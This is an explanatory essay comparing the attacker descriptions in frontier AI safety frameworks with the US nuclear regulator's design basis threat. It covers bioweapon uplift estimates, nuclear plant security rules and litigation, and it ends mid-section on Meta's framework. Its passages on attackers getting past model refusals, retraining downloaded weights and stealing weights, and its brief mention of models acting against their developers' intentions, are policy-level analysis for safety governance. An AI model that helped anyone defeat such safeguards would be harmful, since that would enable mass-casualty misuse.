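# Assumed attackers in frontier AI capability thresholds, compared with the nuclear design basis threat

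## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer calls for stronger safeguards. Developers of the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models set out these thresholds, and the protections each one calls for, in published policies known as safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. Many thresholds describe the person using the model as well as the model itself. For example, a model counts as dangerous once it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon.

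The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea and Anthropic published the first framework in September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds. Publication was voluntary at first, but California now requires it of large developers, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

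### If the model can do this, then that is due

A framework is a set of conditional promises. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have safeguards against misuse before release, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold must have them during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a "Critical" model, it promises to halt further development until it has.

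OpenAI applied the upper rule in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was therefore the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

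The if-then form lets a company write a rule for a danger that does not exist yet. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, gives this as the main reason for using the form, since developers can then avoid both building safeguards years too early and rushing to build them too late. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also says that most frameworks contain two tests in sequence. The term "capability threshold" refers to the first test, in which developers ask whether the model could enable extreme harm with no extra safeguards. If the model could, they ask whether the safeguards they have added bring the remaining risk low enough to release it.

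The "then" half has become looser in places. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

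### Misuse and its vocabulary

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), misuse means deliberately using a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm. An attacker could use the developer's product or steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Frameworks also cover dangers that involve no human attacker, such as a model acting against its developer's intentions, so the thresholds for those dangers don't describe one.

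An example will help explain the remaining terms. Suppose science graduates, each working alone and with little money, want to make a known virus. One in a hundred could do it with textbooks and a search engine, and eleven in a hundred could do it with a certain AI model as a tutor.

The textbooks and the search engine are the *baseline*, the tools the person has anyway. The *uplift* is what the model adds to that, here ten percentage points. "A science graduate, alone, with little money" is the *attacker profile*, the description of the would-be misuser that a developer writes into a threshold. The *threat model* describes who wants to do what, by which route, where they would normally get stuck and how the AI would get them past that point.

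The measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose an older model has already brought the figure up to ten in a hundred. The new model's uplift is still ten points over textbooks, but only one point over what anybody can already use. Developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares its biological and chemical High threshold with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. When the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks in mid-2025, Microsoft and Meta included other companies' current models in the baseline. The Forum worries that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross any threshold, but the additions accumulate. A developer who keeps a fixed baseline can lose ground to less careful rivals, and the threat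 may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Four factors of risk

Ten points of uplift is not yet a quantity of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the standard definition of risk, the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For deliberate misuse the likelihood itself has parts, and for any one kind of attacker the sum looks like this:

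*expected harm per year = number of possible attackers × share who try in a year × chance that a try succeeds × harm if it does*

The total is the sum of the results for every kind of attacker. Multiplying the first two factors gives the attack rate, the expected number of attempts per year.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on a model of this type for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti's version has six parameters, because it breaks "a try succeeds" into several steps, but they fold into the same four factors. The example above borrows its figures. One in a hundred is Righetti's estimate for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the ten-point rise is part of a hypothetical capability threshold whose consequences the report sets out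 to estimate. For that group the main entries are:

| | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those able who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Without the AI, 200,000 graduates are able to make the virus, and together they attempt it 0.006 times a year, or about once every 170 years. With the AI, 2.2 million are able to, and they attempt it 0.13 times a year, or about once every eight years. These figures don't account for people whom the police or other defences would stop. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, and the share of them who try is assumed to double, so attempts by capable people rise 22-fold.

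Righetti repeats the exercise for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and for a much larger group of other people. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before the increase and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, which rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

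The source of each number matters for thresholds. An experimenter could measure the 1% and the 11%, at least roughly, by giving graduates laboratory tasks with and without the model. No such experiment will produce the 0.03 per million, so Righetti had to draw the inputs from past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields and expert judgement. Someone who accepts every laboratory result but thinks willing attackers are ten times rarer would estimate a tenth of the risk.

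A capability threshold mostly describes the third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for one kind of person. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether the model would enable a novice with a basic technical background to create a known threat. It doesn't consider how many such novices there are or how many would want to create one. In the next column of the same table, OpenAI describes the associated risk as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups and individuals. It presents frequency as an expected consequence and gives no figure for it.

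Google is a partial exception. Its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse refers to "additional expected harm", which on a strict reading includes all four factors, though Google doesn't specify a number of attackers or attempts. The attack rate has no stated role in setting the level, but it can matter once a model has reached that level and Google is judging whether its safeguards suffice. Evidence that people often try to misuse such models can then support stronger safeguards, and evidence that they seldom do can support weaker ones.

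### Thresholds of other kinds

Developers and regulators sometimes base thresholds on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from those based on computing power, outcomes or level of risk. These types differ in how many of the four factors they take into account.

The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers can forecast this amount of computing power before training starts. But small models can turn out to be dangerous and large ones harmless, so Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

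An outcome threshold starts from the fourth factor, the harm. Meta names catastrophic outcomes, lists scenarios that could lead to each, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, also includes a definition by outcome. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such a definition sets how severe the harm must be, but assumptions about who would cause it and how often they would try have to come from elsewhere.

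Only risk thresholds, which other industries have long used, account for all four factors. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in ten thousand per plant per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might set how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

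Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, partly because a company that has set its limit beforehand can't so easily justify accepting whatever risk it finds. But they think nobody should rely on risk thresholds alone yet, because estimates of AI risk are poor and a company that must pass a test on its own estimates has a reason to make them low. They advise deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to identify the capabilities at which a model would exceed it, and then basing decisions mainly on those capabilities.

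There is little public evidence that developers have taken the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Companies usually wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have done more in private than they have published. But the published frameworks mostly omit the calculation that should lead from a tolerable level of risk to "a novice with a science degree".

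That may not be a mistake, because nuclear security also works from a postulated attacker. The design basis threat is the official description of the attacker that a nuclear facility's protection must defeat. Guards can train against that description without knowing when, or whether, anyone will attack. But the protection then depends heavily on the description. If a capability threshold describes an attacker who is too weak, or a group other than the one that would gain most from the model, developers will build safeguards against the wrong attacker. Without an estimate of the attack rate, they also have one less way to notice the error. If developers design their safeguards for the attacker named in a capability threshold, is the description good enough for that purpose?

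## The design basis threat in nuclear security

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, decides which attacker the operator of an American nuclear power plant must prepare for. It sets this design basis threat (DBT) in a regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, which gives no attack rate. The NRC's web page *Threat Assessment* calls the DBT a "reasonable hypothetical threat".

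The NRC wrote its first DBT in 1977, without an order from Congress. Two federal judges, Hall and Thomas (2009), describe how it later expanded in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. The 1977 version assumed attackers with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the bombing of the World Trade Center the year before, the NRC added a four-wheel-drive vehicle that could carry people or a bomb. Nelson and Rosenbaum (2008), in *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, a filing in the same case, quote the agency's judgement that the threat, "although not quantified", was probably in a range that warranted protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC strengthened the DBT again, through secret orders in 2003 and a public rule in 2007.

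### The attacker in the public rule

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the official notice of the new rule, prints the old and new wording one after the other. For sabotage, the main changes were these:

| Attribute | Before 2007 | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking force | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, lone individuals or a mixture, through one entry point or several |
| Training and resolve | Well trained, with military skills, and dedicated | Also willing to kill or die, and able to identify the equipment that matters |
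| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Inside help | May include one knowledgeable person, active or passive | Active or passive, with no number of people given |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | A land or water vehicle, perhaps timed to coincide with an assault |
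| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | Included |

Some of these edits made the assumed attacker stronger, while others made the text less definite. Under the old wording, hand-held automatic weapons were the most that a plant had to face. The NRC deleted "up to and", so these weapons became an example rather than the upper limit. It also dropped "several persons" as too subjective but didn't replace it with a number, so the public text no longer gives any indication of how many attackers a plant must be able to defend against.

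The rule is stricter about tactics, requiring an operator to be ready for each listed method of attack. A plan that could defeat one large group but not several small ones, or the reverse, would not satisfy the rule.

There are two DBTs, one for attackers who want to sabotage a facility and release radioactivity, and one for attackers who want to steal material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Power reactors have to defend only against sabotage, because the NRC considers their spent fuel too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. Fuel plants that hold significant amounts of weapons-usable material must defend against both. Before 2007 the two public texts differed. For instance, only the thieves could split into two or more teams. The 2007 rule made the legal requirements the same, and the remaining differences are in classified documents.

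### From the rule to the guards

The NRC's classified "adversary characteristics documents" contain details such as specific weapons and ammunition. The agency derives them largely from intelligence and shows them only to people with a clearance and a need to know. They are formally guidance. The NRC insists that the public rule contains every legal requirement for operators and that the classified documents only explain how to comply. In practice an operator can hardly ignore them, because the NRC also approves the plant's security plan and runs the mock attacks on the plant.

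This split lets the NRC update the details without writing a new regulation, as long as the changes stay within the public wording. When the agency proposed the arrangement, some commenters accused it of making the real rule in secret. Industry commenters wanted the restricted documents to be a formal part of the rule, so that the NRC could not change the details without hearing from them. The agency refused, partly because that might have forced it to publish the documents, but it agreed to write an evaluation whenever it revised them because the threat had changed.

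An operator must defend against the DBT with "high assurance", which is less than a guarantee. Section 73.1 describes only the attacker, while section 73.55 covers protective measures such as barriers, searches and armed responders. Each operator writes separate plans for physical security, guard training and responding to an attack at its site, and the NRC reviews and approves them. One member of the public argued that each plant should have its own DBT, because plants differ in location and in the number of people living nearby. The NRC rejected this proposal, so comparable plants have the same assumed attacker, and the site plans account for local differences.

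The NRC tests protection against the DBT by staging mock attacks. The law requires one of these "force-on-force" exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (January 2014). A mock attacking force tries to enter the most sensitive part of the plant and simulate damage to a "target set", a group of key safety components. In 2012 the agency carried out 23 of these inspections and found deficiencies in eleven, most of them minor. In one exercise, the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. When an exercise shows that protection against the DBT is inadequate, the operator must promptly add more protection.

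How much an exercise proves depends on who plays the attackers. In 2007 the security company Wackenhut managed the mock attackers and also supplied much of the guarding at American nuclear plants. The NRC acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest, but said that it designed, ran and scored the exercises itself, that some of the attackers came from other employers, and that nobody took part in an attack on their own plant. Even a perfectly fair exercise tests the guards only against the attacker in the DBT, so it can't show whether the DBT describes the right attacker.

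As part of the intelligence review, NRC staff follow terrorist tactics and keep in regular contact with the FBI, the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and others. Each year they give the commissioners an assessment of the threat environment. The NRC says staff would notify the commissioners at once if new information cast doubt on either DBT. The agency has carried out threat reviews of some kind since 1979.

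The commissioners don't have to act on what the staff tell them. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the staff proposed adding to the attackers' assumed abilities in the classified part of the DBT. The commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, and the proposal failed.

### How the NRC wrote the 2007 rule

The 2007 rule mostly put into public form what the NRC had already ordered. On 29 April 2003 it had sent operators non-public orders that supplemented the old DBT. It had first consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, and reviewed an analysis of intelligence. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant, and screen employees more thoroughly.

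Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, took the NRC to court over this, arguing that the agency had changed a regulation without following the legal procedure for making one. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a proper rulemaking. In July 2004 another group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the agency to base the DBT on the abilities the September 11 attackers had shown, plus a margin of safety.

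Congress then made the revision compulsory. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told the NRC to rewrite the DBT and to consider twelve factors as it did so:

- the events of September 11
- physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
- attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
- help from several employees
- suicide attacks
- attacks from water and air
- large explosives and modern weapons
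- attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant
- fires, especially long ones
- attacks on shipments of spent fuel
- emergency planning around the plant
- theft of nuclear material

The NRC had to consider these factors but could leave any of them out. It included suicide attacks, waterborne attacks and multiple groups in the text, but omitted fire because it reasoned that fire results from an attack and is not a characteristic of the attacker.

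The number of attackers is secret, but the NRC explained how it set the number. Staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They also studied the small number of known attacks on protected facilities and terrorists' own training manuals. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies took part.

Even with good records, the NRC had to decide what counts as one attack. Several commenters said that the DBT should include at least 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The NRC noted that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate hijackings, whereas the FBI counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The worst case on record is therefore either one attack by 19 people or four attacks by about five people each. Outsiders can't check how the NRC's answer affected the DBT.

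The NRC received 919 public comments. About 820 supported "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stand away from a plant's buildings and stop an aircraft before it hit them. The NRC credited the comments with one substantive change, the explicit mention of cyber attack. It also replaced "one or more teams" with a longer list of ways to attack, because commenters had complained that an operator could read the "or" as a choice.

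The commissioners adopted the rule on 29 January 2007. Four voted in favour, and the fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved it in part and disapproved it in part (NRC voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements*, 2007).

### What operators need not defeat

The NRC argued that there is no theoretical limit to the attacks a person can imagine, so instead of a worst case, its staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. The commissioners also cap the DBT at the largest force against which they believe "private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend". Plant guards generally have only the weapons available to civilians, and the agency thought it would be unreasonable to describe an attacker whom only a military weapon could stop.

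An older exclusion, the "enemy of the state" rule, dates from 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. It exempts operators from protecting their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The NRC distinguishes this rule from the ceiling on the DBT, which depends on what attackers can do rather than who they are. A terrorist group with no government behind it can therefore be "beyond-DBT" if it is large or well armed enough.

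The NRC left air attack, the most disputed case, out of the DBT because shooting down an airliner takes weapons such as ground-based missiles, which it regards as the responsibility of the Department of Defense. It relied instead on the military and aviation authorities to try to prevent an attack, and on operators to have plans and equipment to limit the damage if one succeeded. In 2009 the NRC required new reactor designs to withstand the impact of a large commercial aircraft, but it still left aircraft out of the DBT.

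It is less clear who is responsible for stopping attacks slightly beyond the DBT, such as a ground assault by a few more people than it assumes. Several commenters asked the NRC to define where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The agency answered that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that plants were better off if everyone's plans overlapped. It expected guards facing a stronger force to keep fighting, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". It also opposed replacing them with federal guards, mainly because making one set of employees responsible for running the reactor and another for defending it could cause confusion in an emergency. The federal force would have numbered more than 7,000 and might have cost over $1 billion a year.

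### Did cost set the ceiling?

Critics suspected that "reasonably" meant "affordably", which would have been illegal. Under a 1987 court decision, the NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost, and may consider costs only when it requires more than that. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court, and the State of New York brought its own case.

Nelson and Rosenbaum, the lawyers for the two groups, focused on the number of attackers. They argued that limits on private weapons might explain why guards can't shoot down an aircraft, but that an operator facing a larger assault could lawfully hire more guards. The only objection they could see to requiring this was the expense. They added that the NRC had never found that larger attacks were unlikely, or that police and soldiers would arrive in time to stop one.

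The NRC had already denied the charge in the rule. It said it had based the DBT on its staff's threat assessments, its long experience and the legal limits on private guards. It said it might consider cost later, when comparing ways to meet a particular requirement. In the voting record, one commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, wrote that shields known as beamhenges would provide "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". But he was writing about the shields, which he thought went far beyond what the law required, and not about the number of attackers.

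On 24 July 2009 the court ruled for the NRC. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, found that the claim about cost had "no basis in the record". She wrote that a limit on the size of the guard force could reflect practical difficulties, such as housing a private "standing army". Judge Thomas agreed that the "reasonable expectation" standard was lawful but dissented on aircraft attacks. The NRC had said its own studies showed that a harmful release was unlikely. Thomas objected that every study available in the record indicated the opposite, and that some plants might not withstand the impact of a jet.

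The court decided only whether the NRC had acted lawfully. The judges could overturn the rule only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and could not substitute their own judgement for the agency's on how many attackers to assume. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service continued to say that the DBT left out major types of weapon that terrorists use and fell short of the greatest threat that intelligence agencies considered credible. Their complaint has some force even if the NRC never considered cost, because by the agency's own account the DBT's upper limit depends on what defenders can manage as well as on what attackers can do. An operator can therefore meet the DBT in full and still be vulnerable to an attack that intelligence analysts consider plausible.

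### The proposal of 2026

The Trump administration's overhaul of nuclear regulation now includes the security rules. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise them to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks" (Executive Order 14300). The NRC (2026) published its proposal in June. In the announcement, its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

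The proposal keeps the attacker. Reactors would still have to protect against the design basis threat "as stated in § 73.1". What would change is much of the system around it:

- "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance". The NRC says this alters nothing, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent.
- The minimum of ten armed responders per site would go, and each operator would work out its own number. With the commissioners' approval, an operator could rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside.
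- Operators would run two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would join a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although every plant would still hold at least one a year.
- Some sites that store spent fuel away from an operating reactor could switch to a different set of rules and would no longer have to defend against the DBT at all.

Another change would use the DBT to decide whether a plant must meet most of section 73.55. Operators could choose to analyse whether the DBT attacker could cause a release of radioactivity above a set dose. If they showed that the attacker would fail even with no guards, no alarms and no action by staff, the plant would be exempt. A DBT that is too weak could then leave a plant with no guard force, whereas at present it leads to one that is too small.

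The NRC expects the rule to produce net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to the industry. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman called saving owners money the "clear objective" of the rule, though he welcomed tighter protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels. He also pointed out that the NRC had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. In 2014 that office oversaw the mock attacks and coordinated with intelligence agencies. If nobody has properly taken over the intelligence work, the description of the attacker could become outdated without any change to section 73.1.

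The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October. On the 28th, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a rule about using government test data in licence applications was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

### What makes a description a design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on nuclear security, distinguishes DBTs from "representative threat statements" in its guide NSS 10-G. A government bases both on a national threat assessment. Broadly, a DBT is for places where an attack could do the most harm, and operators design and test their protection against it. A representative threat statement is a looser description of attackers for lesser hazards, which a regulator can use, for example, to draw up a list of required measures.

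American rules also vary with the hazard. Research reactors don't have to defend against either DBT, because the NRC considers the risk from them relatively low. They still need security plans or procedures, access controls and some means of detecting intruders, but they have no defined attacker whom they must be able to defeat.

Going by the American system, a description of an attacker works as a DBT if it has these features:

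1. **Abilities.** It describes what the attackers can do, including their numbers, training, equipment, inside help and ways of attacking.
2. **Evidence.** Its authors draw on intelligence about real attackers and on records of past attacks.
3. **Independent author.** A public authority writes it, and the companies that must meet it do not.
4. **Duty.** Operators are legally bound to defeat the attacker, to a stated level of assurance.
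5. **Usable detail.** The people who design the protection can see the specifics, even if the public can't.
6. **Testing.** Someone plays the attacker against the actual defences, and the operator has to fix what fails.
7. **Review.** The authority checks the description against new intelligence on a fixed schedule and has the power to change it.
8. **Ceiling.** It has an upper limit, and the government accepts responsibility for threats above that limit.

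## The attackers named in developers' thresholds

Developers' chemical and biological thresholds mostly concern two kinds of attacker. One has little scientific training and wants to make a known type of weapon. The other has advanced training, often with money and colleagues, and wants to make something new or more deadly. These descriptions are much shorter than the NRC's. They usually give the attacker's education, funding or both, and little else.

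Most of the current texts date from 2026. Anthropic last revised its policy in July, and the current versions of Google's framework and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* came out in April. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, but the company repeated the same descriptions of attackers in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and still applied the April 2025 document when it assessed Astra in September.

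### People with little training

Anthropic's lower threshold covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model reaches it if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The only guide to "basic" is an example, an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). A civil engineer therefore fits the description as well as a microbiologist does, although the microbiologist would need much less help to make a biological weapon.

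OpenAI calls its equivalent attacker a "novice", which it defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The word "relevant" may exclude the civil engineer, but OpenAI doesn't list the relevant subjects or say how much training is basic. The label is also a little misleading, since someone who never studied science wouldn't meet the definition. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. On a strict reading, Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deployment and OpenAI's doesn't, so a model that could help with production but not deployment would reach only OpenAI's.

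Both are close to the one core threshold that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identified in the frameworks of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with the other resources available to them. This is broader than Anthropic's threshold because the "or" means that help with a single stage could be enough.

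The Frontier Model Forum calls this threshold "non-expert uplift". It found full agreement only that measuring uplift for low-skilled attackers is important. There was no agreement on how much uplift is "significant", so each developer has to judge that for itself. The Forum also warned that information may not be enough for someone who can't get into a laboratory or obtain the materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

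Other developers define this group differently. Amazon's threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reprints, refers to a "non-subject matter expert". This defines people by the knowledge they lack, so it would include a professor of physics. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as of 21 April 2026. G42, an Emirati company, refers to an individual with "only introductory biology experience". Magic, an American start-up, covers people at every level of expertise by naming a "non-expert malicious actor or an expert".

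Microsoft splits the group into "medium-skilled" and "low-skilled" people. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum reprints, someone with a STEM education is medium-skilled, but low-skilled is not defined. A model is at Microsoft's High level if it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat. It is at the Critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. This ordering makes sense because an attacker who knows less needs more help from the model.

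### Experts and funded teams

At OpenAI's Critical level, the attacker is "an expert". A model reaches this level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention category for agents with high mortality and easy transmission. OpenAI doesn't define an expert by degree, field or years of experience, and it doesn't mention money or colleagues. A model can also reach the Critical level with no skilled attacker if it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention once someone has connected it to tools and equipment.

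Experts who want a known weapon do not fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers. The model moves up only if it can enable a novice to create a known threat or if it meets the conditions of the Critical level. Microsoft has a separate level, Medium, for a model that gives some assistance to an existing expert with a known threat.

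Anthropic describes its stronger attacker in more detail than any other developer does. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a "well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace the specialist, so that the team could do everything from designing the agent to deploying it. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international universities. Also as an example, it puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds. The weapon could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

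Anthropic doesn't say how large the team is or how much time it has. It wants to focus on teams that would be realistic for attackers, but it cites no case or intelligence assessment to show that this one is. The threshold also depends on the claim that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. If the main barrier were equipment, or the difficulty of keeping a large project secret, a model that replaced the specialist would add less risk than the threshold implies.

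### Resources without a skill level

Google describes its attacker only by resources. A model reaches Google's critical level for CBRN misuse if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level with the same attacker. A model reaches this level if the uplift creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". The glossary Google added that month doesn't define low or medium resources, severe harm or the reference scenarios.

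The Frontier Model Forum counted Google's threshold as a version of the common one on limited scientific expertise, although Google's wording at the time referred to "a low-resourced actor" and didn't mention expertise. That wording fits both a virologist working alone on personal savings, who might need help with one difficult step, and a teenager with a laptop, who might need help with all of them.

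Google indirectly indicates how capable it assumes the attacker to be when it explains how well developers should protect model weights. It expects the people who would gain the most CBRN uplift to be unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of "OC3", the third of five categories of attacker that RAND, a research organisation, devised for the theft of model weights. Zhang summarises the first category as amateurs, the second as professional opportunists, the third as cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and the top two as the most capable hacking institutions. RAND's typical professional opportunist is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. This description is more exact than almost anything in the developers' biological profiles, but it concerns the ability to steal a model rather than to make a weapon.

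### Benefiting from a model and breaking its safeguards

In a nuclear DBT, the same attackers get past the guards and sabotage the reactor. In AI misuse, the person who would gain most from the model may not be the person best at getting round its safeguards, and developers sometimes describe the two separately.

Google, for example, recommends a security level for CBRN-capable models that includes measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, even though it names weaker attackers in the threshold. It reasons that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so a leak of the weights could be highly damaging.

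Anthropic assumes more capable attackers at its threshold for novel weapons than at its threshold for known weapons. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to defeat reliably. The security needed depends on the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" outside any credible, enforced safety regime. Anthropic sets no fixed upper limit on how strong these actors might be, whereas the NRC's DBT does.

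When Meta tests its safeguards, it assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities depend on how it releases the model. It assumes that attackers who can only send the model requests know the best current techniques for getting past refusals, and that those who can download the weights can also retrain the model. These attackers could be much better at manipulating AI than at biology.

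### Could the attacker do it anyway?

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which categories of capability to track closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is net new if nobody could cause it as described without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. The description can include the scale, the attacker and the cost. A category can therefore still qualify if a large government laboratory can already produce a weapon but a novice would need frontier AI to do so.

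OpenAI's criterion directs attention away from the strongest attackers. It excludes a government that can already make a given weapon, unless the model would let it do so on a larger scale or at lower cost. Such a government may still be more dangerous than a novice, but the model adds less to what it can do. The NRC, by contrast, assumes a well-trained attacking force because guards have to be able to defeat one.

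OpenAI applies the net-new criterion when it selects categories, so a category can meet it without any particular model being above a threshold. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's first framework. Meta's current framework keeps the net-new criterion and lists the attacker among the things that can make an outcome new.

### Starting from the outcome

Meta considers the attacker later than other developers do. Staff and, where appropriate, outside experts first define catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them. Meta then works out which capabilities a model would need to help bring them about, and tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in the outcome. This has been Meta's main test since April 2026. Its first framework used a stricter test, whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario,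 which now applies only as part of one route to the Critical level. Meta prefers to start from outcomes because they change more slowly than model capabilities.

The attackers appear in the scenarios. Meta took both state and non-state attackers into account and distinguishes between high and low skill. It lists three chemical and biological outcomes:

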